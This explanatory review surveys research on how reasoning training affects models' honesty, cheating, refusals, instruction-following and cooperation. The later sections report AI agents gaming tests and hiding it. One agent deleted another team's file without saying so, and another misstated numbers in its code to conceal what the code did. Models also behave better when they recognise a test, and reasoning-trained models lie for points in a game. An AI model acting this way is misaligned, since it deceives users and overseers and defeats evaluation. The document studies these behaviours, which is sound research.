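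Heidari and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. The base models already had one, which became clearer at SFT and then hardly changed. Reinforcement learning may therefore have affected what the larger model said about tests more than how it represented them. SFT seems to matter more in this family than in the o3 results, but the o3 checkpoints can't show what happened before reinforcement learning began. Olmo may also have inherited some of its test awareness from the reasoning models it imitated at SFT.

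Awareness of tests rose during RLVR in only the larger Olmo model, as would be expected if scale and reinforcement learning interact. But two models are too few to establish an interaction, and awareness of tests is not the same as reward-seeking, which vigji's test did not find in Olmo 3. The o3 checkpoints are all the same size, so they can't be used to test for an interaction. That would require contrastive measurements on early and late checkpoints from models of several sizes, all trained on the same tasks with the same rewards.

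## Honesty in reasoning-trained models and their counterparts

A reasoning-trained model is trained differently from its chat counterpart and also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Either difference could change how often it lies.

Studies seem to disagree about how reasoning affects honesty. Reasoning before answering made models more honest in moral dilemmas, but models trained to reason lied more than their chat counterparts in a competitive game.

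### Moral dilemmas with and without reasoning

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) presents dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises the narrator for an analysis that a teammate produced. The narrator can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, also added similar costs to an existing collection, DailyDilemmas.

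The model chooses option A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. In one condition it must answer immediately, and in the other it first reasons for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. Any difference between the conditions comes from the reasoning or from the request to reason.

The main tests used chat versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When made to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made all three families more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial reasoning model, was also more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered.

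"Honesty" here covers more than not lying. One dilemma, in which a video-game player can report a bug or use it to win a match, is mainly about fair play. In another, a babysitter who secretly fed a chicken sandwich to a vegetarian couple's child can tell the parents that the child ate it or claim to have eaten it. Claiming to have eaten it counts as deceptive, but Gemma 3 chose that option mainly to protect the child from punishment. A lower honesty score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more selfish.

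Honesty improved partly because reasoning weakened the models' tendency to pick whichever option came last. Honesty rose more when the deceptive option was last, as expected if this tendency mattered, but it also rose in nearly every case when the honest option was last.

### Why deceptive answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues doubt that having time to find good arguments for honesty fully explains why reasoning makes models more honest, because the request to reason often changed a model's answer before it had written a word. The models also changed their answers on mostly different dilemmas. The average overlap between two models was 0.17, measured as the number of dilemmas on which both switched to honesty divided by the number on which at least one did. At that overlap, two models that each switched on 100 dilemmas would have about 29 in common.

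The team's own explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model back to honesty. They disturbed the models in three ways:

- rewording the dilemma or swapping the order of the options
- sampling the reasoning again, for five attempts in total
- adding a little random noise to the model's internal activity while it reasoned

Each time, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more readily than honest answers changed to deceptive ones.

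The difference in stability between honest and deceptive answers is, on its own, weaker evidence than it looks. A model that answered every dilemma at random, honestly 80% of the time, would also show such a difference. If it answered again, 80% of its deceptive answers would become honest and only 20% of its honest answers would become deceptive, simply because deception is rarer. Its overall honesty wouldn't change, because 16% of all answers would switch in each direction. So rarity could explain the difference in stability, but not why reasoning makes models more honest.

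Averaging out the randomness could explain both. If reasoning worked like a majority vote among three of those random answers, honesty would rise from 80% to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. This is only an illustration, but it resembles the team's explanation that reasoning moves a model toward its more stable default.

Yuan and colleagues also tested stability within a single chain of thought by making the model answer after each sentence. They used cases where reasoning had changed the model's answer, with equal numbers of changes toward honesty and toward deception, so that neither outcome was more common. The model still kept to honest answers for more sentences in a row than deceptive ones, even in some reasoning that ended in deception.

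In a further test, the researchers took two chains of thought that ended in the same answer, recorded the model's internal state just before each answer, and blended one state into the other in small steps. If all deceptive states formed one connected region, the blends between them should also produce the deceptive answer. In Olmo 3, the answer stayed the same at every step for all 294 honest pairs but only 146 of the 294 deceptive pairs. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it stayed the same for all 192 honest pairs and 161 of the 192 deceptive pairs.

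The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no such gap until the researchers added noise, and then only a small one. Reasoning made those models more honest too, so scattered regions of deception can't be the full explanation.

### What the reasoning text gives away

If a model's reasoning led to its decision, a reader should be able to guess the decision from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the decisions of the largest Gemma 3 model from its reasoning, half of which led to honesty and half to deception. They cut off each text just before it revealed the choice, leaving about 1,000 words on average. Gemini guessed correctly for about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only about 53% of those that led to deception.

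The team describes the second figure as no better than chance, but the text was still informative. A reader who ignored it would call both kinds of decision honest equally often, so could not get 97% of one kind and 53% of the other right. If the two figures are the shares of each kind that Gemini got right, it was right 75% of the time overall. When it guessed "deceptive", it was right about 95% of the time (53 out of 56), and when it guessed "honest", about 67% of the time (97 out of 144). It rarely mistook an honest decision for a deceptive one, but it missed nearly half of the deceptive ones.

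Many of these texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and the decision to deceive could come as a surprise at the end. The reasoning from Qwen and Olmo was less orderly, so the team could not cut it cleanly before the decision. They used the first 1,000 words instead, which sometimes revealed the decision. Gemini recognized 81% of Qwen's deceptive decisions and 99% of its honest ones, compared with 73% and 93% for Olmo.

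### What the dilemmas can't show about training

Yuan and colleagues say that the chat models in their main tests had no explicit training to write out reasoning. This is doubtful for Olmo 3 Instruct, which its developers built from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint. The effect of reasoning in that model may partly depend on its earlier training in reasoning.

The team also ran the reasoning-trained versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 and charted how their answers changed when they reasoned, but did not analyse whether these models were more or less honest than the chat versions. The study is therefore good evidence about reasoning mode, but it does not show how reasoning training affects honesty.

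### Sibling models in a game that rewards lying

Taylor and Bergen compared reasoning-trained models with their counterparts. Their main game is a version of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B. The language model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. The model chooses first, in secret, and then sends the other player a message. If it chooses A but announces B, a trusting opponent will pick A to differ, and the model wins.

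The prompt never mentions lying, but it tells the model twice to earn as many points for itself as possible. Taylor and Bergen changed one feature at a time to see whether the model lied only when lying could pay:

- In Stag Hunt, both players can get their best result by cooperating.
- In Nihilism, every outcome is worth zero points.
- In a reordered Matching Pennies, the opponent has already chosen, so the message can't influence the result.
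- In another version, the prompt includes the reminder that "lying is morally wrong".

The table shows how often three of the models announced one choice after making the other. Taylor and Bergen plot these rates but do not list them, so the figures here are calculated from their published test statistics. The Qwen figures are approximate.

| Condition | Mistral Small (chat) | Magistral Small (reasoning-trained) | Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning-trained) |
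|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 19% | 51% | 47–51% |
| Opponent has already chosen | 8% | 21% | about 25% |
| Reminder that lying is wrong | 8% | 3% | about 15% |
| Nihilism | 1% | about 0% | about 25% |

In Matching Pennies, which rewards misreporting, Magistral misreported its choice more than two and a half times as often as Mistral Small. With 144 games per condition, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Qwen's reasoning version also misreported substantially more than its chat version, whose misreporting rate in Matching Pennies did not differ significantly from its rate in any other condition. In Stag Hunt, Magistral's rate fell to 10% and the Qwen reasoning model almost never misreported.

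A rate near 50% could mean that a model picks its message at random. Sending random messages is also good strategy in Matching Pennies, because an opponent who knew that the model always lied could do the opposite of what the message suggests. Magistral almost always told the truth in Nihilism, which is evidence against a general habit of sending random messages. The Qwen model misreported about a quarter of its choices even when no points were at stake, so some of its false messages may have come from confusion.

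The reminder cut Magistral's rate from 51% to 3%, slightly below Mistral Small's 8%, though a gap that small could be due to chance. A model that had stopped caring about honesty, or that would do anything for points, should not respond so strongly to one sentence. The result fits better with a model that treats lying as part of the game until someone objects. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

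### What else differs between the siblings

The game results do not establish that reinforcement learning made these models lie more. The reasoning models also had more training overall and, as Taylor and Bergen point out, may follow instructions better. In this game, following the instruction to maximize points can mean lying. A chat model that ignores the incentive and announces its real choice may be more honest, or it may just be worse at the game.

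The two Mistral models are also an imperfect pair. Their version numbers date the chat model to March 2025 and Magistral to September 2025, and the company could have changed other things in those six months. The reasoning models also produced chains of thought before they chose, and these were longer before false messages than before true ones. This could mean that reasoning leads to lying, or that a model thinks longer when honesty and winning conflict.

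Model size seems to matter less, since rates of misreporting in four sizes of Gemma 3 followed no consistent trend.

Models without reasoning training also lied strategically. All 18 models in the study misreported a choice in at least some conditions. After Taylor and Bergen corrected for the number of comparisons, four were still sensitive to the payoffs: the two reasoning-trained siblings, along with Gemma 3 12B and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, did not show this sensitivity after the correction. Reasoning training may still make strategic lying more common.

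Small changes in prompt wording mattered too. When Taylor and Bergen told Llama 3 70B more explicitly what its opponent knew, the model misreported much less often in Matching Pennies. A difference between a reasoning-trained model and its counterpart could therefore partly reflect how each fills in details the prompt leaves out.

### How both results can be true

In the dilemmas, the model gives advice, so it can tell someone to confess without losing anything or contradicting an instruction. In the game, the model makes the moves itself, and the prompt gives it a goal that honesty can obstruct. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that what a model recommends may not match what it would do under stress.

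Reasoning could also have opposite effects in the two settings through the same mechanism. In the earlier illustration, a majority vote among three random answers raised honesty from 80% to 90%. If a model is honest only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers honesty to 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35%. If reasoning strengthens a model's usual answer, it will raise or lower honesty depending on whether that answer is honest. A game that rewards lying also gives a model an incentive to change its usual answer, and reasoning may help it identify that incentive.

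Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. But the experiments they cite, by the economist Valerio Capraro and colleagues, used deception games, which have more in common with Matching Pennies than with advice about a dilemma. The difference between models and people may therefore be partly due to the different tasks. Reasoning doesn't always make models more honest either. Taylor and Bergen cite work by Thilo Hagendorff (2024) in which asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more deceptive in short written scenarios.

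Reasoning training does not lower honesty on every test. Byrnes predicts that it will when honesty gets in the way of the task. Matching Pennies supports this prediction, but on MASK, which also puts models under pressure to mislead, DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than its counterpart V3.

A better experiment would test both models on both tasks, with and without reasoning. In the game, researchers could make the reasoning-trained model choose its move immediately, as Yuan and colleagues did with their dilemmas, and see whether it still misreported more than its counterpart.

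### Cheating among the newest agents

The models in these two studies are small or old by the standards of December 2026. The broadest comparison of newer models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched that month. One of its tests covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

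Deleting the file is misconduct, but not in itself a lie. Cheating becomes a matter of honesty when the agent hides or denies it. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The rates in Gray Swan's test range from almost never to most of the time:

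| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training agents like these. If it pushed every model toward cheating by a similar amount, and nothing else counteracted it, the rates should be closer together than they are. Even among Google's models, the highest rate is almost eight times the lowest. The overall range therefore suggests that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often.

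But the range doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless or that it explains the differences, because the tracker compares unrelated models and developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning each one received. A low rate could come from checkers that are hard to fool, or from later training that repaired the damage done by easily fooled ones. The experiments on bluffing suggest only that differences in reward could produce a range like Gray Swan's.

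### How much a cheating rate depends on the test

A single model's cheating rate can also vary widely with its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models working in teams. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had earlier seen an empty record. The models were not trained between these conditions, yet the difference between 33% and 94% is about as large as the range across Gray Swan's 20 models.

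Some models may also behave better because they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. These results are tentative and come from a few days of work, but they suggest that a low cheating rate can partly reflect a model's ability to spot a test.

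The ranking of models can also change between tests. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable misstated the numbers in its code, which concealed what the code did. Its descriptions of its work seemed innocent, so peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly accused it of cheating.

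Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was less within reach. Post-training may therefore suppress cheating only while honest work still succeeds. In 72% of cheating cases, the chain of thought included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often describing it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. That is more encouraging for monitoring reasoning than the 53% from the moral dilemmas, but more than a quarter of the cases still had no explicit rationale.

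Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed as many tasks as before.

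## Refusals and instruction-following after reasoning training

An agent that cheats on a task disobeys its user, even if it never lies. Measuring compliance therefore requires tracking both how often a model declines harmful requests and how often it follows legitimate instructions. Training that makes a model more inclined to finish any task it is given could lead it to follow more legitimate instructions but also to decline fewer harmful requests.

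Refusal and instruction-following don't measure how humanlike a model is. A base model does neither reliably. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model gave real help with 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The other replies were not all refusals, because off-topic replies also count as safe. Developers add most refusal and instruction-following after pretraining, so the fair baseline for a reasoning-trained model is the chat model built from the same base.

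### When RLVR should leave refusals alone

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a condition under which RLVR would not change safety at all. They suppose that every answer follows one of a limited number of paths. Path *r* has a fixed chance *g*(*r*) of earning the reward and a fixed chance *s*(*r*) of being safe. Training maximizes reward minus β times a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The best possible result multiplies each path's probability by *w* = exp(*g*/β) and rescales the total to 1, so that:

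change in safety = Cov(*s*, *w*) / E[*w*]

This is again the selection term of the Price equation, the covariance between success and safety. If the two are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose half of a model's paths succeed. If 80% of both the successful and the failing paths are safe, training doesn't change the overall safety rate. If instead 70% of the successful paths and 90% of the failing ones are safe, the model still starts out 80% safe, but training with β = 1 raises the successful share from 50% to 73% and lowers the safety rate to 75.4%.

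Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change when independence fails, based on how far the path probabilities move. The limit can be very loose, allowing a change of 100 percentage points for a model that goes from succeeding half the time to always succeeding. The penalty adds little protection, since its weight in their runs was 0.001 or less. At that weight, the best solution in the example uses almost only successful paths, and safety falls to 70%.

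Long commercial runs are unlikely to meet the condition. The Olmo team dropped the penalty, and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference copy. Both also rewarded general helpfulness on some prompts, where a refusal may score badly, so success and safety are probably not independent. The theory is also incomplete even for pure mathematics training, where the training set contains no harmful requests and neither the reward nor the penalty acts directly on the model's responses to them. Refusals then depend on how changes to shared parameters affect those responses, which the theory leaves out.

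### Harmful answers before and after

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on five collections of harmful requests, 1,418 in all. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points across six comparisons, while SFT on reasoning traces raised it by 24.8 points across two. The results were less consistent on the largest collection, which has 1,000 requests.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
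|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
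| Qwen2.5-32B chat | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average improvement comes from the two runs that started from a mathematics model which gave harmful answers most of the time. The rate of harmful answers rose in the other four RLVR runs. Most of those rises are small enough to be due to chance, but the one in the 32-billion-parameter chat model is nearly four times its standard error. The phrase "maintains safety" is therefore slightly too strong for the models that were safest before this training.

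SFT still did far more damage to the same chat model, but it also improved the model's mathematics far more. On the 2024 AIME, the RLVR version improved from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem in 30, while the SFT versions reached 60.0% and 53.3%. Training that barely changes a model's mathematics is unlikely to change its refusals much, so the comparison can't show how RLVR would affect refusals if it produced the same gain as SFT.

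### Weaker refusals in R1-style models

Much of the alarm about reasoning models concerns models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared one of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on adversarial questions, using a scale on which 1 is safest. On questions about deception, the distilled model scored 0.35 and the chat model scored 0.91. DeepSeek trained the distilled model only to imitate R1, so reinforcement learning of its own cannot have caused the low score.

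The two models also differ in more than their reasoning training. DeepSeek built the student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time in the tests by Cho and colleagues. Some of the gap may therefore come from the student's base model.

A cleaner experiment shows that training a model to imitate reasoning can weaken refusals by itself. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-32B. One copy learned from the full chain of thought and the final solution, the other from the final solution alone. Harmful answers increased substantially in the copies trained on full reasoning and much less in those trained only on final solutions. Unlike Olmo's base models, these models often refused harmful requests before the training, so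 it could reduce their refusals.

The copies trained on full reasoning tended to justify helping, for instance by concluding that a request was educational. Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with the chain of thought, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either kind of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn persistence from the traces, so a model that has learned to work around obstacles in mathematics may treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

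This bears on Byrnes's claim that imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning counts as reinforcement learning. The same teacher wrote both sets of solutions, but the long reasoning caused most of the damage, so imitating such a teacher was not enough on its own to cause it. However, reinforcement learning had shaped that style of reasoning, and the experiment did not include long reasoning written by people.

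### Refusals across the Olmo 3 stages

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show what happens when a developer includes safety examples. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on SORRY-Bench and on a second collection, AILuminate, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Each cell gives the share of unsafe final answers on SORRY-Bench, then on AILuminate.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
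|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 8.9% / 13.8% | 3.0% / 4.8% |
| After preference optimization | 12.2% / 18.2% | 5.3% / 8.9% |
| After RLVR | 7.6% / 15.3% | 3.9% / 9.8% |

The base model's rates were 39.0% and 35.4%, so both versions became much safer overall. Preference optimization made both less safe. RLVR then made the reasoning version safer on both collections, while the chat version improved on one and got slightly worse on the other.

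The reasoning version is less safe than the chat version at every stage, but RLVR did not create the gap. The chat version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so its low rates reflect refusals gained afterwards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that this later SFT removed reasoning traces and used answers from several OpenAI models, including GPT-4. Those answers may have passed on the OpenAI models' refusals.

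The same study includes models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench depended heavily on the type of task:

- precise instruction-following: 10.3%
- code: 25.7%
- mathematics: 35.1%
- general chat: 55.7%

Of the four, only general chat is above the base model's 39.0%, perhaps because a judge of general answers rarely rewards a refusal. If reinforcement learning eroded refusals regardless of what it rewarded, all four should be above it. The results fit the view that the reward determines whether refusals become more or less common, but they don't isolate the reward's effect, because the training prompts also differ and the base model received its requests in another format.

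Writing out reasoning also matters, separately from training. When Latif and colleagues switched on reasoning mode in Qwen3 models, the pooled unsafe rate rose at all four sizes:

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase at 8 billion parameters just misses statistical significance. Larger models were generally safer, and reasoning reduced their safety less, but results from four small models in one family can't show whether this pattern holds for commercial models.

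### Obeying format and length instructions

To test whether models follow legitimate instructions, researchers favour constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. IFEval, the standard test, has 541 such prompts. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), training the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO lowered its IFEval score from 62.4 to 59.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

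*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attached such constraints to 420 mathematics problems and compared several kinds of training. The table shows how often each model satisfied every constraint.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RLVR | RLVR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
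| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

One percentage point is only about four problems, and these base models followed instructions poorly to begin with. Only the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model started with a score high enough to fall much. SFT halved its score, RLVR alone lowered it by about a third, and adding RLVR after SFT barely changed it. When RLVR alone included a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer, the score ended at 14.5%, close to where it started.

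Training on human writing doesn't necessarily preserve instruction-following either. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on human-written solutions of mixed quality, its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell from 64.2% to 52.8%. Training the base model on Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same problems raised the score to 68.9% with the chain of thought and 71.7% without it. The quality of the solutions could explain much of this difference.

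### Whether disobedience grows with reasoning, training or size

The best evidence concerns the effect of reasoning length on instruction-following. Fu and colleagues gave a model distilled from R1 further reinforcement learning with different limits on the length of its answers. Before this training, the model satisfied every constraint on 17.1% of problems. This rose to 19.0% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. Mathematics scores moved in the opposite direction, falling from 36.1% to 28.7% with the short limit and rising to 39.8% with the long one. All the runs lasted three epochs (passes through the data), so the length limit mattered more than reinforcement learning itself.

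Long reasoning may cause a model to lose track of its instructions. Repeating the constraint at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised full obedience from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder would probably help little if the model were no longer inclined to follow instructions, so losing track of them seems a better explanation.

Reasoning does little harm to instruction-following on ordinary prompts. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and IFEval scores were 0.55 to 3.52 points lower with it on. Scores for four Tencent Hunyuan models stayed level or rose. These averages understate the effect of reasoning, since 10% to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail in the Qwen models. Reasoning helped with constraints that need planning, such as counting or organizing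 the whole answer, and hurt with exact details such as punctuation. Scores on exact details fell by 8.5 points overall but only about 2 when the compared answers were similar in length, so longer answers probably gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

The loss from reasoning does not rise or fall steadily with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest lost the most and the 14-billion-parameter model lost the least, but the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than the 14-billion-parameter one.

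There is little evidence on how the number of RLVR steps affects obedience, and it doesn't suggest that models become more disobedient with more steps. In OpenAI's midtraining study, scores on most chat tests, including one on following the company's rules, rose as RLVR went on. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that during SFT on long reasoning, larger models first got worse at following instructions and then recovered, so a test after one pass through the data would have exaggerated the loss.

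### Erosion or missing training

Both kinds of compliance respond to training aimed at them. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following in reasoning models without reducing their reasoning performance. The Olmo team included checkable instructions among its RLVR tasks, and Ettinger and colleagues report an IFEval score of 93.8 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model after its extended run, compared with 81.9 for Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter chat model and 78.7 for the R1 student built on the same Qwen base. On IFBench, a harder test, the scores were 68.1, 36.7 and 23.8, in the same order. On both tests, the R1 student, which only imitated reasoning, scored below the Qwen chat model, and the Olmo model, which had a great deal of RLVR, scored highest by a wide margin.

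Refusals can come back quickly too. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning brought harmful answers from several R1 students close to zero on two tests. Its explanation is that reasoning training masks safe behaviour without erasing it. Jia and colleagues also made an R1 student safer with reinforcement learning that rewarded safety, and its AIME score rose slightly. But repairs aren't always that easy. In a different reasoning model, Latif and colleagues cut unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9% with only 30 training prompts and a method based on random parameter changes, but their GRPO run on 1,000 prompts barely helped.

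Even if a model's refusals are easy to restore, reasoning training may have weakened them, so missing safety training isn't necessarily the whole explanation. The s1.1 and OpenThinker models started from a chat model that usually refused. SFT on reasoning weakened those refusals, and the lack of safety examples left the damage uncorrected. The R1 student built on a mathematics model may have had few refusals to lose, so missing safety training explains more of its behaviour.

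The evidence that RLVR weakens refusals and instruction-following is less strong than the evidence that SFT does. Short RLVR runs changed both much less than SFT did, and the Olmo results rose or fell with the type of task rewarded. Still, the rise in harmful answers from the 32-billion-parameter chat model suggests that even a short run on mathematics may make a model less safe. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train copies of one safe chat model by SFT and by RLVR until they were equally good at mathematics, with and without safety examples, and then compare their refusals.

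## Cooperation and consistency of values

Economic games can show how a model weighs its own gain against other players' gains, because they leave the decision to the model. Tests of refusal and instruction-following measure whether it does what it is told. Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated much less than chat models in these games, but newer evidence is more mixed. Other researchers have tested how consistently models choose, which matters for value drift because a preference that changes with the wording of a question hardly counts as a value.

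### How the public goods game works

The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. In one common version, four players each start with 100 points and secretly choose whether to keep them or put them all into a shared project. The experimenter doubles the points in the project and splits the total equally among all four players, including any who kept their points. Each contribution of 100 points therefore returns 50 points to every player.

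| Other players who contribute | Final points for a player who contributes | Final points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more, whatever the others do. But each player ends with 200 if everyone contributes and only 100 if everyone keeps the points. Economists call a player a free rider if they share the proceeds without contributing. More generally, if the project multiplies contributions by α and *N* players share the result, each contributed point returns α/*N* to the contributor. The dilemma exists whenever α is between 1 and *N*.

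### Reasoning models and chat models in 2025

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models on this game, as well as on a Prisoner's Dilemma and the Dictator Game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each model played 100 single-round trials of each game. The table shows how often the models cooperated and what share of their points they gave away in the Dictator Game.

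| Chat model → reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The gaps are largest in the pairs whose relationship is least certain. Li and Shirado assume that GPT-4o and o1 share training data and algorithms because OpenAI released them within months of each other, and assume the same about the two Gemini models. The two DeepSeek models are directly related. V3 almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which left R1 little room to cooperate less, but R1 clearly cooperated less in the public goods game. The Claude pair is a single model with reasoning mode off and on, and turning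 reasoning on reduced cooperation by only 4 to 6 percentage points in the first two games.

Writing out reasoning can also lower cooperation in a chat model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. This drop is most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and it happened without any change in training. Claude's small drop shows that reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect.

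The two OpenAI models also played ten rounds in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it profited from GPT-4o's contributions. But all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. When the models played together, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

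In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens and can contribute any number of them to a group project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and splits the total equally among the group. If all seven players contribute everything to one project, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one keeps all 20, that player ends up with 47.4 and the others with 27.4. Players also choose each round between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option.

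| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

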